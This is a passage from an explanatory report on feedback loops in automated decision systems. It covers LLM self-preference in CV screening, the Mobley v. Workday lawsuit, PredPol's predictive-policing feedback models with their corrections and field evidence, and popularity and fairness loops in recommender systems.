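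Xu and colleagues reduced the bias with simple measures. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61%. Adding two much smaller models and taking a majority vote cut it to 30%. Choosing at random would also eliminate self-preference, so an employer using the vote would have to check that the small models can tell a good applicant from a bad one.

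### What happens once applicants adapt

If hiring software ranks machine-written CVs higher, applicants have a strong reason to use a language model. While only some applicants use one, the rest lose interviews for reasons unrelated to their ability. Once everyone uses one, the advantage largely disappears, but employers can no longer learn much about applicants from their writing.

Something like this has already happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of a tool that writes cover letters. Workers with access to it sent letters that were better tailored to each job, and the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that customised applications once predicted whether a worker would complete the job, but no longer do. In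 its simulation of a market without this signal, workers bore most of the losses and employers were largely unaffected. Employers therefore have little financial reason to fix the problem.

According to Cui and colleagues, employers responded by relying more on workers' job histories. A job history is harder to fake, but it records who hired the person before. Someone shut out of earlier jobs has less to show, and a good cover letter, which might once have got them a first chance, now counts for less. Language models could therefore make hiring depend more on past hiring, even when the screening software is unbiased.

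Xu and colleagues suggest another loop, which they call lock-in. If the leading model's style wins interviews, more applicants will adopt it, entrenching it in the applicant pool. Their simulations covered only single rounds of shortlisting, so lock-in is a prediction. Whether it also affects retraining depends on what the hiring model is trained to predict. A model trained on who got interviews would learn the preference for that style, while one trained on job performance might unlearn it.

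### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over screening software concerns Workday, a California company whose human resources software many large employers use. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). He also claims that the software disproportionately screens out African Americans, people over 40 and people with disabilities, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The federal agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination filed a brief supporting his claims.

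Workday says the claims are false. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability."

No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings so far concern who can sue, whom they can sue and under which laws:

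- Judge Rita Lin first refused to dismiss the whole case in 2024. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers, because they had plausibly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).
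- On 16 May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over, so that they could join the age claim. This certification was preliminary, as Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) explains.
- On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it.
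- On 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. This is the latest step listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The agency ruling matters most under monoculture, when many employers use the same hiring software. If only employers could be liable, an applicant rejected by 100 of them would need to file 100 lawsuits, each about a single decision, and it would be hard to see that the rejections had a common cause.

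Neither side's public argument settles whether the software is biased. Software that never sees race, age or disability can still infer them from clues such as an employment gap. But 100 rejections don't prove bias. Recruiters at the company that Li and colleagues studied turned down 95% of applicants, and at that rate about one in 170 average applicants would fail 100 independent screenings in a row. Comparing how often the software advances each group for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues did for pymetrics, would provide better evidence. They could do this because pymetrics gave them its records, but Mobley's lawyers will have to get Workday's through the court.

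## Predictive policing software and the crimes it records

Software that tells police where to patrol learns from incomplete data, much as hiring software learns only about the applicants someone chose to interview. Some offences, such as drug possession, usually enter police records only when an officer is there to notice them. Researchers have analysed the feedback loop most exactly in PredPol, an American product that police departments bought to make better use of patrol hours. Their calculations suggest that the loop is weak for the crimes PredPol was mainly meant to predict.

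### What PredPol predicted

For each shift, the software gave a department a list of 500-by-500-foot boxes on the map where it predicted a certain type of crime. Officers were supposed to visit the boxes when they had time and deter crime by being there. The inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes, and included nothing about race or individual people.

The method comes from earthquake research. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, treat a crime like an earthquake that makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. The predicted rate in a box at time *t* is

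λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the box's usual daily rate and each *tᵢ* is the time of a past crime in the box. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a box usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. The day after a burglary, the predicted rate is about 0.047, more than twice the usual rate. A month later it has fallen to about 0.021.

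The model estimates μ from past records too, so it uses recorded crime as a proxy for actual crime. All its data about a box come from crimes that someone reported or an officer discovered.

### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey estimates drug use without relying on police data. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's census data.

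Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and similar across racial groups, but drug arrests were concentrated in two areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. If police had followed the algorithm throughout 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

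In these results, the algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to the data for later days. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the feedback but not how strong it would be in a real city.

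The survey places drug users at home, but police may find them elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac respond that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing. Street dealing could still explain part of the 200-fold gap, though probably not all of it. The feedback result doesn't depend on the survey.

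### An urn that sends out patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues replaced the software with a model simple enough to solve exactly. For example, in a town with an east side, a west side and one patrol a day, an urn would hold one ball for each recorded crime, red for the east and black for the west.

1. The department draws a ball at random, and its colour decides where the officer goes.
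2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. If not, it adds nothing.
4. The next day it draws again.

Each side's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of the recorded crimes, and the side without a patrol adds no records that day. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at the true local rate, which is generous to the police. They compare the result with an ideal in which each side gets patrols in proportion to its actual crime.

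Suppose the east and west sides of a city have equal crime, and officers discover a crime on 10% of patrols. The records start at 200 crimes for the east and 100 for the west, perhaps because police used to patrol the east more. The software assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, so about 2,000 of the next 3,000 go east and discover 200 crimes, while 1,000 go west and discover 100. The totals are now 400 and 200, and after another 6,000 patrols they are 800 and 400. The east still gets two-thirds of the patrols and still appears from the records to have twice as much crime.

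So with equal crime, the initial inequality doesn't grow on average, but the process doesn't correct it either. Chance matters more when there are few records. If the urn starts with two red balls and one black, the probability that the east's share of patrols ends up below any value *x* is *x*². Among such towns, the west ends up with most of the patrols in 25%, and the east gets more than nine in ten in 19%, although the two sides are identical.

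### When one side has slightly more crime

Now suppose patrols discover crime 10% of the time in the east and 11% in the west, and each side starts with 100 records. The table shows average results for rounds of 1,000 patrols.

| Round | West's share of patrols | Discovered, east | Discovered, west | Records afterwards, east and west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50 | 55 | 150 and 155 |
| 2 | 50.8% | 49 | 56 | 199 and 211 |
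| 3 | 51.4% | 49 | 57 | 248 and 267 |
| 4 | 51.9% | 48 | 57 | 296 and 325 |
| 5 | 52.3% | 48 | 58 | 344 and 382 |

The west has 52.4% of the crime (11/21). Its share of patrols passes that level in the sixth round, at 52.7%, and keeps rising. The west gains records faster both because it has more crime and because it gets more patrols, but the model treats the whole difference as crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that the west eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference in crime.

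The theorem describes where the process ends, but getting there can take a very long time. If the calculation continues, the west's share reaches 60% only after about 134,000 patrols, or 18 years at 20 patrols a day. A department would probably replace its software long before the process ended.

The loop runs faster when the areas differ more. It also runs faster when old records expire, as they do in PredPol, because recent patrols then make up more of the data. In an urn simulation using Lum and Isaac's figures for Oakland's two busiest areas, each record had a 1% chance of expiring each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, whose correct share of patrols was 56.7%.

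PredPol sent officers to the boxes with the highest predictions, rather than drawing lots as in the urn model. In the town with equal crime, all of the first 3,000 patrols would therefore go east, and recorded crimes there would rise from 200 to 500 while the other side of town stayed at 100.

### Counting a discovery for less where patrols are likely

The correction follows from writing down how often each side gains a record. Let *p* be the chance that the patrol goes east, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol discovers crime in the east and in the west. The chance of a new record on any day is

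east: *p* × *a*  west: (1 − *p*) × *b*

These depend on *p*, so they reflect past patrols as well as crime. Ensign and colleagues therefore keep a discovery in the east only with probability 1 − *p*, and one in the west only with probability *p*:

east: *p* × *a* × (1 − *p*)  west: (1 − *p*) × *b* × *p*

Both sides now have the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), so new records arrive in the ratio *a* to *b* however the patrols are divided, and the contents of the urn settle at the true ratio of crime.

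For example, suppose 90% of 1,000 patrols go east and the rest go west, and officers discover crime on 20% of patrols on either side. They record 180 crimes in the east and 20 in the west. The department then keeps 10% of the eastern records and 90% of the western ones, which leaves 18 from each side and discards 164 of the 200. If it instead divided each record by the probability of the patrol that produced it, the weighted count would be 200 on each side, with no records discarded. Lenders can use the same kind of weighting for loans they rarely approve.

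The correction changes only the data going into the software, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulations, each covering a year. The patrol shares fluctuated wildly without the correction and didn't settle at the right level, but with it they fluctuated around that level, though still noisily.

The correction relies on some demanding assumptions. If officers stop and search more people per patrol in the east, they will discover more crime there for the same amount of offending, and the correction won't remove the difference. The chance of a patrol in each area must also be above zero and below one. When software always picks the top boxes, a patrol there is certain, so 1 − *p* is zero and the correction discards every discovery. Finally, the department has to know which crimes its officers discovered.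 Crime reports from Plainfield, a New Jersey city that bought PredPol, didn't distinguish these from crimes the public reported, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

### The developers' reply

PredPol's developers say this loop has little to do with their product, because it mostly used crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, chief executive Brian MacDonald said the company didn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Some customers used the software to predict them anyway. The Markup (2021) found nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald responded that the company advised against this but that departments made their own decisions.

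The urn model can test the reply. Residents report crimes on both sides of town every day, wherever the officer happens to be. If they report at the true local rates, the urn settles where the west's share of patrols equals its share of all new records:

*x* = [*wxb* + (1 − *w*)*b*] / [*wxb* + *w*(1 − *x*)*a* + (1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*)]

Here *x* is the west's share of patrols, *w* is the weight on discovered crimes, and the remaining weight is on reported crimes. The results below again use discovery rates of 10% and 11%.

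| Share of new records that come from patrols | West's eventual share of patrols |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| About 90% | 70.3% |
| About a third | 53.6% |
| About 6% | 52.5% |
| None | 52.4% (its true share of crime) |

Even a small proportion of public reports stops the runaway feedback loop, and a large proportion makes the distortion negligible. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), police on the scene account for about 6% of reported crimes, and victims and witnesses for around 80%. On these figures, the developers' reply is largely right about burglary, but it doesn't apply to a department that adds drug offences.

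Ensign and colleagues rightly emphasise that residents' crime reports reduce the distortion without removing it. Their simulation of PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reports. But all of these results assume that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

### Who calls the police

Suppose the east and the west each have 100 burglaries a month, and residents report 60 in the east and 40 in the west. The software will send 60% of patrols east. This imbalance arises without feedback, and the correction can't fix it because it adjusts only the data on crimes that officers discover.

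*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes for Bogotá and removed some according to how often victims in each district report them. Two forecasting models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report crimes less often, whatever the actual crime rate. Those districts lose protection, which is a different harm from too many patrols.

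It is hard to say which neighbourhoods this affects, because studies disagree about who reports crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found in 2012 that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report a crime than white and richer ones. *Human in the Loop* (2018), a doctoral dissertation by Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, cites American research covering 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely to report. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people also report more when they see the police as just and legitimate.

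Crime reports can also depend on policing, although the urn model assumes they don't. Isaac describes a study of 26 American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household thefts. This would add a weak feedback loop, in which more policing leads to more recorded crime, which in turn draws more policing. But Isaac also cites a study of Milwaukee that estimated a loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat Frank Jude. If harsh policing discourages calls, it reduces the records from the places where police are most active, which would lead the software to send fewer officers there.

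An audit of crime records can't fully determine how much crime is missing from them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes. On some days the algorithm chose the boxes and on others a police analyst did, and officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

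*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests under the two methods. Brantingham and Mohler founded the company, so they had an interest in the answer. The table combines the three divisions, using the paper's counts adjusted for unequal numbers of days.

| | All arrests, analyst days | All arrests, algorithm days | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days |
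|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| Number of arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 | 169 | 326 |

Across the divisions, the racial shares barely changed. Inside the boxes, the Black share was higher on algorithm days, but not significantly so in a test that allowed for differences between divisions (*p* = 0.40).

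Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the boxes also contained about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9% to 8.5%. But if the patrols added to the recorded crime, this comparison would understate their effect.

Isaac objects that the analysis used raw counts although the divisions had very different populations. Using arrests per 100,000 residents, Isaac found a statistically significant rise in arrests of Black people inside the boxes. But a significance test depends on the actual number of arrests. In one division, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 2 to 9, and converting 9 arrests among, say, 6,000 residents into a rate of 150 per 100,000 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Isaac is right that,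 with so few arrests in the boxes, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there was none.

The trial also compared the algorithm only with analysts, whose own choices may have been biased. And it couldn't have detected a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated within the same divisions. Crimes that officers discovered on algorithm days went into the records that analysts used too, so any loop would have affected both methods.

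### Leaked predictions and low accuracy

The Markup's 2021 investigation used 5.9 million PredPol predictions that the news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The predictions covered 38 American cities and counties. In at least 32 of them, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the area as a whole. In one neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an assault or vehicle burglary 12,187 times in nearly two years, although the company said the police department had mistakenly set up too many shifts.

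MacDonald answered that people in the targeted neighbourhoods reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it couldn't determine whether the predictions were disproportionate to the real risk, but its figures show who would have faced the extra police attention if officers had followed the software.

In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. PredPol didn't adopt it, and MacDonald told The Markup that it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That objection is harder to dismiss than a lender's complaint about lost profit, because a patrol can protect the people who live in a neighbourhood as well as burden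 them. Whether more patrols or fewer would be fairer depends partly on what officers do when they arrive.

The benefit depends on the predictions being useful, and in Plainfield they weren't. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions in 2018 matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate is low partly because the software made 80 predictions a day, while Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if each crime had matched a different prediction, the rate would have been about 1.4%. The share of crimes the software anticipated is more informative, and it was also low, at 34 of 336.

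By then the business was failing. Los Angeles dropped the software in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it hadn't bought the code that made the predictions.

### The loop outside simulation

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have observed a runaway loop in a working police department. The loop requires officers to follow the predictions, discover crimes they would otherwise have missed, and record them in categories the software reads. The field evidence suggests that at least one of these steps often failed.

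In Plainfield, police visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations during the relevant shift, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. In the 11 departments that gave The Markup arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Los Angeles officers did make more arrests in the areas the algorithm selected. But Isaac found that property crimes made up 10.7% of arrests in one of the trial's divisions, while minor offences such as loitering and drug possession made up over 41%. Most arrests for these minor offences couldn't have influenced forecasts of burglary and car theft.

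This evidence covers one product and a few departments. The Markup asked other departments for records of officers' visits to predicted locations, but nearly all refused or said they didn't have them. Police still use other forecasting tools. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives a knife crime model at West Midlands Police in England as an example, and lists feedback loops among the risks of such systems.

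Recent research on the loop still relies on simulation. In 2025, She and colleagues simulated predictive policing, among other systems, using artificial crime data. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting from the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's method with traditional hot spots policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to places with many past crimes. PredPol's method was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse in a longer run. In some of the simulations, the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland.

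Hot spots policing also developed a feedback loop. A department that cancels its software and goes back to mapping past crimes still relies on records that its own patrols helped create.

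## Recommender systems that learn from what they showed

Residents weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing when they report crimes in places where the department sent no officer. Streaming services and online shops get much less of this outside information. Their recommender systems, which rank songs, films or products for each user, learn mainly from clicks, plays and purchases, and people rarely click on something they haven't seen. Users can still search for an item or hear about it from a friend, but most records of their choices also reflect what the system showed them.

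Under Pagan and colleagues' classification, this is a model loop. Recommender systems can also create a sampling loop when badly served users leave.

### Two equally good songs

Suppose 1,000 people a day open a music app that ranks songs by total plays. All of them notice the song in first place, but only 200 notice the one in second place. Songs A and B are equally good, and 10% of the people who notice each song play it. By chance, A starts with 12 plays and B with 8.

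| | Plays of A | Plays of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| After 1 day | 112 | 28 | 80% |
| After 7 days | 712 | 148 | 83% |
| After 30 days | 3,012 | 608 | 83% |

Song A's lead over song B has grown from four plays to 2,404. Ranking by plays per showing wouldn't help if the app counted every visit as a showing of both songs, because A would then score 10% and B 2%.

The app gets 120 plays a day whichever song comes first, so B's artist bears the whole loss. Unlike a lender that turns away people who would have repaid, the app has no financial reason to look for its mistakes.

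Amplifying popularity isn't always harmful, since it can bring a high-quality item to more people, as Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) point out in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. But it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because it was good or because the system displayed it. Imitation makes this harder. According to the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), users tend to follow the majority, which makes the data more lopsided and increases the pressure to conform.

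### Users who become more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used a simulation to study how repeatedly retraining a recommender system affects its users. In each round, ten new items appeared and each of 100 simulated users chose one. Their choices depended on how much they expected to like an item and how high it ranked. An item in tenth place had to appeal to a user about six times as much as the item in first place to be chosen instead.

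The team compared six ranking methods, including a random order and an ideal ranking based on users' true tastes. In one version, they trained each method once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they retrained it every round from the 11th to the 100th. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and ten in common would score 10/90, or about 11%.

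After a single round of training, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal ranking, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, every method except random ordering pushed the overlap above the ideal level. The overlap kept rising without a matching rise in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who enjoyed their choices least generally had the most overlap with the user most similar to them. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the system may serve people with unusual tastes especially badly because it describes everyone's taste with a few common patterns.

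The simulation probably understates how useful recommendations are, because real listeners don't know most of the songs in a catalogue. The simulated users knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so they could learn very little from a recommender.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tested three recommendation methods using about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 simulated rounds, each method recommended films, users accepted some of them (mostly those near the top), and the method learned from the records with the accepted films added. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three methods, and the range of films recommended narrowed.

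The paper also gives a simple argument for why this happens. Suppose the data contain *D* ratings, users accept *K* recommendations, and the recommended films are more popular than those in the data by an average of θ. The average popularity in the data then rises by

*K*θ / (*D* + *K*)

The next model learns from the more popular mix of films and recommends even more popular ones. The argument assumes that θ stays positive, so it doesn't apply to a system designed to recommend less popular films.

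Women made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. During the simulation, the mix of genres in their records drifted further from its starting point than men's did, and moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. The simulation didn't model changes in taste, so only the system's representation of women's tastes changed. Women's records may have drifted further partly because they were shorter. The average woman had rated 144 films and the average man 174, and adding the same number of films changes a shorter record more.

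Results from real listening records are broadly similar. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on data from the music site Last.fm, and most intensified popularity bias for women. The study didn't simulate retraining, so its result covers only a single round of recommendations.

### When badly served users leave

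*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services that users can abandon, such as speech recognition that misunderstands their accent. In its model, the worse the service works for a group, the fewer of its members stay. The group's size in the next round is the number who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers.

One of their examples is a service with a single setting for everyone. Group A is best served at −1 and group B at +1. Training minimises the average squared error, so it picks the average of all current users' ideal settings. A user whose ideal setting is *d* away from the chosen one stays with probability e^(−*d*²). Suppose A starts with 180 users and B with 140, and 100 newcomers join each group every round.

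| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Setting | Share of A who stay | Share of B who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 140 | −0.13 | 47% | 28% |
| 10 | 236 | 124 | −0.31 | 62% | 18% |
| 20 | 439 | 109 | −0.60 | 85% | 8% |

Two groups of exactly equal size would stay equal, with the setting at 0. But any small lead grows by about 10% a round at first.

As this happens, the firm's total rises from 320 users to 548. If it kept the setting at 0, each group would settle at about 158 users, or 316 in all. So a firm that is paid by the number of users and can offer only one setting would do better by letting group B leave. If it could give each group its own setting, it would keep everyone, which is a commercial argument for personalisation.

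Hashimoto and colleagues propose a different training method for firms that don't know who belongs to which group. It ignores errors below a threshold and penalises larger ones by the square of the excess, so the model has to improve for the people it serves worst. The firm needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group. In a simulated task with two groups, ordinary training usually became much less accurate for one of them after about 300 rounds, while the new method stayed at about 80% accuracy.

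The researchers also tested the method on workers recruited online, who retyped tweets with autocomplete software and then rated it, giving 1,000 responses in all. Among workers given tweets in African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for tweets in standard American English. But the workers only said whether they would keep using the software, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from their answers.

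The method can treat deliberately corrupted data as if it came from a neglected minority, since both produce large errors. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the people for whom errors are largest may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

### A fairness rule that drives people away

A common fairness rule can create this loop. Suppose a video app can predict perfectly who wants an alert about a football match, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B want one. Without a fairness rule, the app makes no mistakes in either group.

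Now suppose the app has to satisfy demographic parity. If A has 600 users and B has 400, it makes the fewest mistakes by alerting 80% of each group. Group A still gets perfect service, but 160 people in group B get an alert they didn't want. If unwanted alerts make people leave, group B shrinks, and the advantage of choosing the rate that suits group A grows.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues proved a more general version in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019). Without a fairness rule, a firm that can set a separate cut-off for each group picks the best one for each, regardless of the groups' sizes. Demographic parity and equal opportunity link the two cut-offs, so the firm has to compromise in favour of the larger group. Requiring the same cut-off for everyone has the same effect. If errors drive people away, under the paper's conditions a group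 whose share starts to shrink keeps shrinking. In simulations with invented data, one group ended up as a small minority even when more people joined it each round than joined the other group.

Requiring equal error rates prevented this, because both groups then left at the same rate. But a firm could also meet that requirement by serving the better-off group worse, which is levelling down again. The right rule also depends on why people leave. If loan applicants give up because lenders refuse them, whether or not the refusals are mistakes, demographic parity would do more to keep both groups applying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that firms often don't fully know what drives people away.

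### Women artists on streaming services

Artists depend on how high a streaming service ranks them. For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men, about what would make recommendations fair. The musicians generally opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all nine wanted services to promote women's music. Some wanted women to make up half of all recommendations. One warned that a sudden change could make listeners leave.

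The researchers then tested a widely used recommendation method on Last.fm data. Women made up 25.4% of the artists it recommended and 25.3% of those that users had listened to, so the method was neutral by that measure. But the first woman appeared in about eighth place on average, while the first man was usually first or second. Some of this gap may come from listeners who play hardly any music by women, since their lists could make the average position much lower even if the method ranked women fairly for everyone else.

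The team moved every man down the ranking by a fixed number of places and simulated 20 rounds of retraining in which users listened to all of their top ten recommendations. Moving men down seven places raised women's share to almost two percentage points above their share of the original listening, and moving them down 20 places raised it by more than six. Feedback loops can entrench an imbalance, but in this simulation the loop helped to reduce it, because over time the retrained model began to recommend more women by itself and the team had to move fewer artists.

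Real listeners don't play everything a service recommends. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) repeated the simulation with four kinds of listener, including some who stopped partway down the list and some who were 10% more likely to choose music by men. Over five rounds, the listeners' behaviour affected the results much less than the ranking rule did. But a 10% preference is mild, and none of the simulated listeners left the service.

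Moving the highest-ranked woman to first place increased women's exposure more than FA\*IR, a more elaborate algorithm with a target of 50% women. FA\*IR changes a ranking only when women are statistically significantly underrepresented, and that test is lenient at the top of a list. At the usual 5% level, it would allow the first four artists to be men, since that happens by chance one time in 16. However, FA\*IR spread exposure more evenly among women artists. Without it, women's exposure was more concentrated on a few artists than men's was. A rule that helps women on average could therefore mainly help those who are already famous.

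The main evidence from a live service comes from Spotify, where about one in five streams went to female artists (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020, *Gender representation in music streaming*). The full paper, *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, found that women's share was slightly higher among tracks recommended by editors or algorithms than among tracks listeners found themselves. This doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because earlier recommendations may have influenced what listeners now look for.

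Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer report that the Spotify research also found that increasing women's share of recommended tracks led to a continuing rise in women's share of the tracks listeners chose themselves. If so, the feedback loop in the simulations also occurs in practice. But the Spotify team examined streaming records, and listeners who were already becoming more interested in women's music might have been recommended more of it.

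### Random slots and weighting

A service can break a popularity loop by giving some slots to items at random. Suppose the music app has only one slot and always shows A, because it estimates that 10% of people would play A and only 6% would play B. The true rate is 10% for both. Showing B at random about 225 times would be enough to tell 10% from 6%, at two standard errors. If the 6% estimate were right, the app would have lost about nine plays by showing B instead of A.

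Testing one song this way loses few plays, but testing a million neglected songs would take 225 million showings and could lose up to nine million plays. A service therefore has to choose which items to test, for example by using exploration bonuses like those in the hiring study.

A service can also correct its existing records by dividing each play by the chance that the user saw the item, much as a lender can correct for rarely approved loans. In the first example, everyone noticed A but only a fifth of visitors noticed B. Each play of B therefore counts as five, and its 20 daily plays count as 100, the same as A's. The correction depends on knowing that chance. If B's chance were wrongly estimated at a tenth, B would look twice as good as A. Rare showings also make the estimates unreliable, since one play of a song with a one in 1,000 chance of being seen counts as 1,000 plays. Weighting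 can't help a song that the system never shows, so it works best alongside some random slots.

In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make simulated users less alike and serve them better. They recommend that services at least record which recommender was running when a user made each choice, because otherwise nobody can later work out what users were likely to see.

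### What the remedies cost

The 2021 music study measured how re-ranking affected accuracy, meaning how well the top ten recommendations predicted the artists users had played. Moving men down five places reduced accuracy by 2.2% on average, seven places by 4.9%, ten places by 6.7% and 20 places by 15.0%.

These figures don't measure how much less people would listen. The accuracy measure counts a recommendation as a mistake if the user had never played the artist, even if they would have enjoyed the music. Chaney and colleagues also note that testing on records shaped by an earlier recommender favours systems similar to it. If earlier recommendations had steered these listeners towards men, the test would exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by recommending women. Lesota and colleagues found that methods less prone to amplifying popularity weren't necessarily less accurate, so a service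 may be able to reduce that bias with little loss of accuracy by choosing a different method.

Tests on live users would give better estimates, but few researchers have run them. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies used stored data without updating the model. Their own review included only studies that tested a remedy over repeated rounds or on live users. They found 24, two of which weren't about recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulation, seven used only live tests, and three used both.

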